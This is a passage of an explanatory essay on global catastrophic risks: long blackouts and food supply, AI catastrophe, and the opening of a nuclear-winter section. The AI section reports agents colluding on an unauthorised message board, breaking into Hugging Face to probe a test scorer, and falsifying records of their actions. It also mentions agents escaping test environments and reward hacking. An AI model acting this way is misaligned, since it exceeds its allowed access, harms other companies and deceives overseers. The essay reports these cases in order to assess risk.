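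*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate of 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent for the world's diesel stocks. Farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, mostly diesel, so these stocks could run the world's farm machinery for about 16 months, but only if hospitals, waterworks and lorries used none of the diesel. The paper suggests keeping petrol, of which there is slightly more, for essential transport.

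William Graham, chairman of the EMP Commission, estimated for Congress in 2008 that a city has about three days' food. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, a 2016 conference paper by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, estimates that the world stores enough food for about four months, and North America enough for almost ten, if people waste little and eat an almost vegan diet. Most of this food is grain. North Americans could therefore starve in their cities while silos a few hundred miles away were still full.

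In the first months, transport matters more than crops. A government could reserve diesel for grain trains and lorries, or move people towards the grain. It would also have to tell them where to go. Denkenberger and colleagues propose a worldwide network of shortwave radios with protected backup power, partly to prevent panic by letting people know that a plan exists. This seems sensible, but both the radios and the plan have to be in place before the power fails.

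### Deaths in past blackouts

The Iberian blackout affected between 50 and 60 million people. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the final report by an expert panel that ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up, attributes the rapid rise in voltage to weak control of voltage and reactive power, oscillations, and sudden drops in generation. Power stations disconnected one after another. The cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts the last reconnections at about 17 hours.

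Officials confirmed eight deaths. Four came from causes such as fires and carbon monoxide, which are a danger when people light candles or run generators indoors. A count like this misses anyone who died because, say, an ambulance arrived late, so researchers also estimate excess deaths:

excess deaths = observed deaths − deaths expected without the blackout

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used daily deaths between 2010 and 2024 to estimate how many people would have died without the blackout, allowing for temperature, Covid-19 and public holidays. They found 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days (95% credible interval 28 to 300), an increase of 2.4%, and no clear excess in Portugal. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the excess deaths in Spain.

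Over the whole week, the Spanish estimate falls to 72 excess deaths, with an interval from −202 to 319. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, and that including days when the power was back on makes the result less clear.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval from −35 to 330. The excess was only the twelfth highest of the 162 days compared, and the paper doesn't claim that the blackout caused it. The two estimates are close, but they don't independently confirm each other because they concern the same deaths. The blackout probably killed more than eight people, but nobody can say with much confidence how many more.

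Texas had a longer outage in much worse weather. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power during the February 2021 freeze, some for about four days. Grid operators cut off customers deliberately because the system was less than five minutes from a collapse that might have taken weeks to repair. The state health department counted 246 deaths, most of them from cold, while BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 excess deaths. Neither figure separates the effect of the blackout from that of the freeze.

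Puerto Rico is the most useful case because its blackout lasted for months. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited almost 11 months for power. The official death toll was 64 for most of that time. A Harvard-led team surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with an interval from 793 to 8,498. The families surveyed blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths up to February 2018, allowing for the many people who had left the island, and the government adopted their number.

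| Blackout | Length | Without power | Deaths counted individually | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 10 to 17 hours | 50 to 60 million people | 8 | 167 in Spain over three days (28 to 300) |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to about 4 days | 4.5 million homes and businesses | 246 | About 700 (426 to 978) |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Up to 11 months | 3.3 million people | 64 | 2,975 over five months (2,658 to 3,290) |

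Other national grids have failed recently. Chile lost power across most of the country in February 2025, and Cuba's grid collapsed more than once that year. ENTSO-E investigated a blackout in North Macedonia and blamed excessive voltage, according to Balkan Green Energy News. These outages ended within hours or days, so they provide little evidence about the effects of longer ones.

### Why outside help changes the result

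Puerto Rico's 2,975 deaths were less than 0.1% of its population. The island imports most of its food and went months without a working grid, but it avoided mass starvation because ships kept bringing food, fuel and generators, repair crews came from the mainland, and well over 100,000 people left. A blackout across North America would remove most of that help, because Mexico could not send enough generators and 600 million people would have nowhere to go.

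Multiplying the death toll of a short blackout doesn't give a reliable estimate for a long one. If Spain's 167 excess deaths recurred every ten hours for a year, about 146,000 people would die, or 0.3% of the population. But the people who die in the first three days are mostly frail or unlucky, while after two months without deliveries, healthy adults would be starving too. No modern blackout has lasted that long without outside supplies.

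Past blackouts are modest evidence against the kind of rapid social collapse that Denkenberger and colleagues describe, in which hungry city dwellers riot, migrate and split into ever smaller groups. In Spain, the police, firefighters, ambulance crews and utilities worked together well, and Puerto Rican society held together for months. But people in both places had good reason to expect help, and they might behave differently if they thought nobody was coming.

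### The claim that nine in ten Americans would die

The most widely quoted death toll for a national blackout, up to 90% of Americans within a year, goes back to a July 2008 hearing whose transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, had read an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which a nuclear weapon explodes high above Nebraska. A year later in the story, 90% of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked Graham whether this was realistic.

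"We think that is in the correct range," Graham replied. He admitted that nobody had experienced losing the infrastructure of a country with 300 million people, most of whom don't grow their own food. But he said that people had once lived without it, and that probably about 30 million could survive in a basically rural economy.

The 90% figure therefore came from a novel, and Graham defended it with a rough historical comparison. Neither man cited a model, and nobody seems to have published one that produces the figure. In The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, Lowell Wood, a physicist on the same commission, puts the commission's estimate of deaths from a blackout of more than a year at "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". Tens of millions could mean less than a tenth of the population, though Wood goes on to say that most Americans would die.

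The historical comparison is weak. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could have fed more. By 1910 it had 92 million people and still exported wheat, though hardly any farms had tractors or synthetic fertiliser. Farmers in 1910 did have railways and factory-made ploughs, so that comparison isn't perfect either, but it suggests that 30 million is far too low as a limit on what the land can support.

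Graham could still be right about the death toll, for a different reason. Americans in 1860 had horses, wells and the skills to use them, and most people today have none of these. If tens of millions died, most would probably die in the first year or two, while the survivors were learning to farm by hand. Estimating the deaths would require modeling that transition, which the comparison with a rural economy leaves out.

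Pry (2014), who later became the commission's chief of staff, told Congress that either a severe solar storm or a nuclear pulse "could kill 9 of 10 Americans through starvation, disease, and societal collapse". This stretches the original claim, because Bartlett and Graham were discussing only a nuclear pulse. Graham and Pry (2017) subtitled *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack* "An Existential Threat", which makes sense when applied to a country but not to humanity.

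### Growing food without industry

Cole and colleagues ask whether the world could feed everyone if industry stopped indefinitely. Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40% below the world average for 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70% below it. From these figures, they estimate that preindustrial yields were roughly 60% lower than today's.

The world loses about 35% of its food after harvest, and the paper assumes people could halve that loss. Farmers would stop growing food for biofuel and livestock, slaughter most animals and keep enough cattle to pull ploughs. Beans and other legumes would add nitrogen to the soil, and ash from wood dug out of landfills would supply potassium. With these changes, the food supply would be 115% of what humanity needs. If people also cleared all the world's forests for farming, which the paper treats as a last resort, the figure would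 be 380%.

A 15% surplus would disappear if 13% of the food rotted, burned or stayed with people who already have enough. The surplus is also a world average. In the model, Europe and Africa can't feed their own populations, so 440 million people move, most of them to North America by sailing ship. Cole and colleagues explicitly leave out politics and economics, and it is hard to imagine North America admitting 400 million hungry people during its own blackout. They add that extra food sources would probably make moves between continents unnecessary.

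Moersdorf and colleagues use current data instead of old harvests. They divided the world's farmland into small squares and compared yields of wheat, corn, rice and soybeans with the use of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. Their model has the form:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input or a local condition, and each β measures how strongly that x is associated with yield. Because the left side is a logarithm, losing an input multiplies the yield by a fixed factor. For example, if the β for machinery were a hypothetical 0.3, losing the machines would multiply the yield by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, a 26% loss.

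They then reduced the inputs to what might remain after a global loss of infrastructure. In the first year, farmers have fuel for their machines and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, but no electric or diesel irrigation pumps. From the second year, the machines, fertiliser and pesticides are gone too, leaving only manure from working cattle.

| Crop | Yield loss in year 1 | Yield loss from year 2 |
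|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Losses are largest where farming is most industrial, reaching 75% in parts of Central Europe. The next table shows the losses by continent alongside Cole and colleagues' estimates of food. An adult needs roughly 2,100 kilocalories a day.

| Continent | Months of stored food (Cole and colleagues) | Kilocalories per person per day without industry (Cole and colleagues) | Yield loss, year 1 and later (Moersdorf and colleagues) |
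|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 9.7 | 5,500 | 30%, then 48% |
| South America | 5.0 | 3,300 | 25%, then 44% |
| Europe | 6.9 | 1,300 | 25%, then 44% |
| Asia | 3.4 | 2,200 | About 32% throughout |
| Oceania | 13.2 | 7,400 | 30%, then 48% |
| Africa | 1.7 | 1,800 | About 26% throughout |

Africa has the smallest yield loss but is still short of food, because its yields are already low and its stores are small. North America loses almost half its yield and still has more than twice the food it needs, which is further evidence against Graham's limit of 30 million.

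The two papers disagree sharply about how much European crop yields would fall. Cole and colleagues assume that current yields are seven times preindustrial ones, so losing industry would cut them by 86%. Moersdorf and colleagues expect an average loss of 44%. With that figure, Cole and colleagues' calculation would give Europeans about 5,000 kilocalories a day instead of 1,300, and nobody would need to leave.

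The truth is probably somewhere in between, because Moersdorf and colleagues have good reason to think their loss estimates are too low. They had no usable data on seeds, and most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy each year from large companies. More fundamentally, the model compares places that use many inputs with places that use few. Farmers who use few inputs today have suitable seeds, hand tools and long practice, while a Bavarian farmer who lost the use of his tractor last month has none of these. The model also estimates yield per hectare, so it leaves out losses from fields that nobody manages to plant.

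The model also predicts, oddly, that rice would do better without pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues suspect comes from poor data. It overestimates the lowest yields too.

Denkenberger co-wrote both papers and works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that promotes preparation for such catastrophes, which is a reason for some caution about how achievable the solutions are. Neither paper predicts that everyone would eat, but they make it plausible that farmland would not be the main constraint and that survival would depend on getting through the first year or two. Moersdorf and colleagues want people to spend the first year, while tractors still run, making hand tools and wagons and learning to farm without machines.

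### Would the collapse be permanent?

Denkenberger and colleagues think a loss of industry is unlikely to directly cause human extinction. The food estimates support this view, since even half the present harvest would feed billions of people. The researchers worry more that cities, and cooperation between groups larger than a clan, might disappear and never return.

Fuel is one reason a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first. The first industrial societies dug coal from near the surface, and much of the easiest coal and oil has gone. Rebuilding might have to start with charcoal and water power, which would be slower and might stall. But some large coal seams still lie close to the surface, hydroelectric dams would still be standing, and engineers would know that generators are possible, which nobody knew in 1750.

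Metal ores have also become poorer, but this argument is weaker because the metal already mined is now in buildings, cars, power lines and landfills, and much of it is purer than any ore. A small surviving population would have more steel than it could use for generations, though the steel would rust in the meantime.

Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that technical information might also be lost for good, through the trauma of the catastrophe and even through genetic selection among the survivors. Total loss seems unlikely, because libraries on every inhabited continent hold printed books on chemistry, medicine and engineering. Practical skill is easier to lose. Few people can build a large transformer from a textbook, and that skill will disappear within a few decades unless those who have it teach others.

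The effect of climate on recovery is less certain. Farming developed during roughly 10,000 years of unusually stable climate, and survivors might have to rebuild in a less stable one. People already farm in climates from the Sahel to Finland, so instability might slow recovery rather than prevent it, unless conditions changed faster than farmers could adapt.

A second disaster, such as the supervolcano or asteroid that Denkenberger and colleagues mention, could drive a weakened humanity extinct before it recovered. The danger grows with the length of the collapse. Suppose the chance of a natural disaster that a scattered preindustrial population could not survive is 1 in 20,000 per year, an invented and probably pessimistic figure. The risk is then about 1% over 200 years of recovery and about 39% over 10,000 years. Faster recovery would therefore reduce the risk of extinction.

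All these obstacles matter much less if the blackout is regional, because factories elsewhere could build transformers and foreign engineers could install them. Denkenberger and colleagues are unsure whether other countries would help, do nothing or conquer the stricken region. Conquest would be terrible for the people who lived there, but even a conqueror would probably want to restore power. A permanent collapse of civilisation would almost certainly require the loss of industry nearly everywhere, and few of the possible triggers could cause that.

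People have rebuilt complex societies in many places where earlier ones collapsed, which is some comfort. But they usually had other societies nearby to trade with and learn from, so they recovered with outside help, as Puerto Rico did. Nobody has observed a recovery from a worldwide collapse, so any probability given for such a recovery is largely a judgement.

Recovery might also leave the world worse off. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that the trauma could make later catastrophes more likely, including a global totalitarian state. The trauma could also leave people with worse values, which they might then build permanently into an AGI. They doubt this last possibility, because losing industry would delay AGI considerably and the bad values might have faded by then.

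## How advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and what the evidence shows

A loss of industry would be permanent only if the survivors failed to rebuild. An AI catastrophe might be permanent because an AI system, or the people in charge of it, could stop everyone else from recovering. People could lose control of capable systems that pursue unintended goals. Someone could deliberately use AI to kill on an enormous scale, most plausibly with a disease. Humans could also slowly lose their influence over governments and economies without anyone attacking them. None of this has happened, so the evidence consists of experiments, much smaller incidents and arguments about what more capable systems would do.

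### Loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

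The argument that this could end in catastrophe usually goes like this:

1. Companies build AI systems that can plan and carry out long projects better than people can.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Those goals lead the systems to seek power and avoid shutdown.
4. The systems gain enough power to overcome human resistance.
5. People never regain control.

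Unintended goals are common because developers train modern systems by rewarding results, not by writing their goals by hand. A system may learn to earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a generally sceptical article, mentions an agent rewarded for scoring points in a racing game. It learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of racing to the finish.

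The most disputed step in the argument is that an AI with unintended goals would seek power. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well might seek them whatever its developers trained it to do. In *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal Philosophy of AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect conflict because resources are scarce and people plan to keep AI under control. But a system that schedules trains needs track and electricity, and it would have little reason to take over the army to get them. The argument is much stronger for a system with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, than for one with a narrow job that it can finish.

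Cappelen and colleagues also consider "supernumerosity", a route to catastrophe without superintelligence, in which millions of AI systems, each about as capable as a person, run large parts of the economy and many weapons. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### The Hugging Face attack

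In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human supervision. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and each agent was supposed to work alone.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

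Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of flaws in the test, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before METR had investigated, described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They already had a simpler way to cheat, but assumed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

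METR could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. In that text, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. At least 96 falsified parts of the record of their actions. However, METR saw only small tests of this, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people.

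This is strong evidence that capable systems can pursue unintended goals together, and that recognising a rule doesn't guarantee they will follow it. It is some evidence that they will seek extra access to achieve their goals. It provides little evidence about whether AI could defeat determined human resistance. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. The agents were also trying to pass a test, a far more limited goal than governing a country.

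The investigation also had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates METR would examine. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour, and it could not run the main model itself. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were outside the agreed scope. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that air-crash investigators get.

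The attack was unusually large, but it wasn't the only incident. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had disclosed agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. This was probably still true in July by their strict definition, because people had a clear way to stop the attack on Hugging Face and used it. The incident comes much closer to a loss of control by Somani and colleagues' definition, because oversight failed for several days. The safety report had also warned that models were increasingly finding loopholes in tests and distinguishing tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities until after release.

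### Misuse in biology

An AI system could also be dangerous while doing exactly what its user wants. Biological misuse would become a global catastrophe only if someone wanted to cause mass death, AI gave them knowledge they lacked, they made a working pathogen, and it spread faster than people could contain it. The main dispute is how far AI can replace laboratory experience. A beginner with excellent written instructions can still fail, because cells die, samples get contaminated and much of the skill comes from practice.

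Bengio and colleagues write in their safety report that AI systems can already give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than a test showing that the models do help. Bengio and colleagues also say it remains hard to tell how far material barriers still hold people back.

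The best direct evidence is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 novices used either AI models or the internet alone to carry out laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. The primary endpoint, the main test chosen in advance, was completing the core sequence of tasks. About 5.2% of the AI group completed it, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

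Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

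The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so the trial is poor evidence about them, and it provides no evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and might benefit more from help with design. A group of five determined people with a year to practise might also do better than most of the volunteers.

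Newer evidence is mostly expert judgement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review that uses incident records up to the end of August, cites a recent international expert consensus that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse, partly through better pathogen design. The experts may well be right, but their agreement does not measure the risk. The review also finds strong evidence of AI misuse in cyberattacks and fraud, which are serious crimes but far from a global catastrophe.

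### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe in which AI might never attack anyone. In this scenario, AI first becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, including management and government. Companies and countries that refuse to use it fall behind, so most adopt it. Institutions have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and as that need disappears, they respond less to what people want. Eventually people have too little influence over institutions to reverse the change.

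The most disputed step is the claim that people would lose political power once nobody needed their work. Pensioners are a counterexample, since they do little paid work and politicians still court them, but they live in states that depend on other people's work and taxes. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens, and many are dictatorships. Norway has a great deal of oil and is a healthy democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions might survive automation if people build them early enough.

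The evidence so far concerns only the beginning of this process. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In one experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. In another study, after several months of using AI to detect tumours, clinicians became worse at detecting them without it.

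These results make it plausible that people will defer to AI more than they should. They don't show that voters, courts or parliaments are losing control, and much of the dependence may be no worse than relying on satellite navigation to drive. It would help to track how often officials overrule AI advice, or whether an organisation could still function without its AI.

Some writers would not call even a complete loss of political control to AI an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues classify as existential extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI governs but people keep considerable personal freedom, although Bostrom's definition could include it.

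### Why an AI catastrophe might be permanent

A permanent catastrophe is easier to imagine with AI than with a blackout. An AI system with a goal might act on purpose, change its methods when people resisted, and keep preventing recovery for as long as it ran. By contrast, a geomagnetic storm passes within days, and repair crews can then start work. An epidemic slows as survivors become immune and people avoid one another.

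The Hugging Face agents acted on purpose and adapted quickly. When one found a promising way in, hundreds left their other projects within hours to help. But they did not stop Hugging Face from shutting them out.

A 2025 RAND study examined whether AI could cause human extinction, the most extreme kind of permanent harm. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team ignored whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

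The RAND team thought that even firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, which the team thought very difficult but could not rule out. The clearest threat came from industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Yet the study found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

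In all these scenarios, an AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. The Hugging Face agents met at most a small part of one of these requirements, which was hiding what they were doing.

AI's need for human maintainers matters most to whether a catastrophe would be permanent. The Sociable reports that the RAND team expected the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. An AI that killed most of humanity today would therefore probably soon stop working, and the survivors could rebuild without opposition. But the same dependence would give an AI with long-term goals a reason to keep people alive and working under its control. Such control could be permanent even if humanity survived. RAND's study did not assess this possibility,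 so its result is reassuring only about extinction, one of the two outcomes in Bostrom's definition.

Vermeer also says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This is a good reason to doubt that a badly designed system would wipe out humanity as a side effect. It is less reassuring about a system that deliberately tried to remove human opposition, since doing so could bring humanity most of the way to extinction even if that wasn't the goal.

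Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity might survive advanced AI. They start with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each "survival story," one of these premises is false.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | AI never becomes powerful enough, because the science is too hard | Recent progress and heavy investment suggest otherwise |
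| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each country or company has an interest in continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts at control create conflict |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail:

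P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier protections having failed. As a made-up example, if each probability were 50%, the chance of destruction would be about 6%.

Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, and over such a long period survival has to be nearly permanent too. Suppose that oversight of powerful AI had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, which is also an invented figure. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years would be:

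1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Assuming a constant yearly risk may be too pessimistic, because people would learn from near misses and well-behaved AI could help with monitoring. Still, a safeguard can be inadequate over a thousand years even if it looks excellent over a decade.

The taxonomy is useful because optimists who use it have to say what they are relying on. But it favours the pessimists, since it starts from the premise that very powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, a premise many sceptics reject. A world in which many powerful AI systems with different owners hold one another in check, roughly as states do, also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four stories.

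### The case against alarm

Sceptics generally accept that AI can do serious harm. Their best argument is that a takeover would require many things that don't exist yet, most of which people would see coming. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that people supply AI with its chips, electricity and networks. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity. It could do without people only if robots ran everything from mines to chip factories, and people would have a chance to intervene at each major step towards such an economy.

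This is a strong argument against sudden extinction in the near future, and RAND's team reached a similar view about maintainers. It is much weaker against a gradual loss of influence, which could happen while AI still depended on people, as rulers have always depended on those they ruled. The chances to intervene also help only if people take them, and there might never be an obvious moment to stop, because companies would automate mines and factories for profit.

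Richards and colleagues also compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. They are right that treating a harm as infinite would let any far-fetched danger outweigh every ordinary problem. But a 1% risk of extinction, if the risk is really that high, would be worth worrying about even if the harm were finite. The disagreement is then about the probability, which Richards and colleagues think is very low, mostly because of physical limits that automation would remove.

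The July 2025 Brookings article argues that AI systems are tools that do nothing unless people tell them to, and that general intelligence is remote. It cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. It also says that large language models are no longer improving exponentially, and that there is "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents are close to doing AI research, even at the level of a human technician.

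Some of this is now out of date. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Bengio and colleagues report that, in a year, the programming tasks agents could reliably complete went from ones that would take a person under 10 minutes to ones that would take about half an hour. METR's investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis of some 1,300 long transcripts. They said the agents were often unreliable, but this is at least technician's work. The survey may still be right about scaling alone, but companies have added other methods, and Bengio and colleagues say that much of the recent progress came from techniques applied after initial training.

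The Brookings article is more convincing when it treats unintended goals as a problem of badly specified tasks. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. The agents had impossible assignments and an automatic scorer to satisfy, so they were in effect still trying to collect points, and we don't need to assume a hidden ambition to explain what they did. But Brookings also expected the harm from such failures to stay within a particular domain, and this one spread from a test into another company's computers. The article says that building superintelligence would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on the problem. It disagrees with the people it calls alarmists mainly about how soon that will matter.

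In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when inventors move fast. They also think people can control AI without perfecting its goals, by limiting what it can access, auditing it and giving it important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. Both work in the field and contributed to the 2026 safety report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

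Slow adoption would give governments time to respond to job losses, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in a company's internal test before any customer was involved. Proving reliability in minor tasks also works less well if models can tell when they are being tested. The attack does less to weaken the rest of the argument, because the agents communicated through a shared software service that wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Stricter separation might have stopped the attack on the first evening, even if nobody had solved the problem of unintended goals. Pessimists would reply that OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, failed to provide that separation.

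## Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change appear on almost every list of global catastrophic risks, and there is more direct evidence about them than about an AI takeover or a year without electricity. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and the planet has already warmed. The worst cases would be far worse than any of these events, so estimates of them still depend heavily on models and judgement.

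### Blast deaths and famine

A nuclear war would kill people in and around the targets through blast, heat and radiation. Smoke from burning cities might then cool the planet and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists call severe cooling of this kind "nuclear winter". It could kill many more people than the explosions, but researchers disagree about whether it would happen.

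In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues published the most prominent estimate of the famine. They modeled six hypothetical wars, assuming that each put a different amount of soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. They used a climate model to estimate the cooling and dimming, then crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have left.

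| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
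| United States and allies, Russia, China | 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The three wars with 250 weapons differ in the size of the bombs, which ranges from 15 to 100 kilotons. In the largest war, temperatures over farmland fall by up to 14.8°C, and the calories from crops drop by about 90% after three or four years. In the smallest war, the calories from crops drop by 7% for five years, which would still be a bigger fall than any since records began in 1961.

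The deaths also depend on what people do. Xia and colleagues assume that all international food trade stops, and that people eat the stored food in the first year and half of the grain now fed to animals. Stopping trade is a strong assumption. They calculate that this would leave about 5% of the world's people without enough food even with no war and normal harvests. That is roughly 350 million people, more than the 255 million estimated for the smallest war, where people eat some of the animals' grain. The lowest famine estimate therefore mostly reflects the halt in trade.

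Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, wasted none and people ate all the grain now fed to animals. Countries are unlikely to share that much after a nuclear war, but because enough food would exist, two billion deaths would be partly a political outcome. With 150 million tonnes, these measures would fall far short of making up for the lost food.

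Xia and colleagues' estimates are too low in some respects because they leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground as soot damaged the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations of the 5 and 150 million tonne cases to study the ultraviolet light. Other omissions make the estimates too high, since farmers could switch to hardier crops and people could eat seaweed or food grown without sunlight.

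Soot strongly affects how nuclear war ranks. The 360 million direct deaths in the largest war are about 5% of the model's population, below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. A full-scale war might still pass that threshold through hunger and disease in the countries that fought, especially if high-altitude explosions also disabled their grids. But the estimates of billions of deaths all depend on soot reaching the stratosphere.

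### Would the soot rise high enough?

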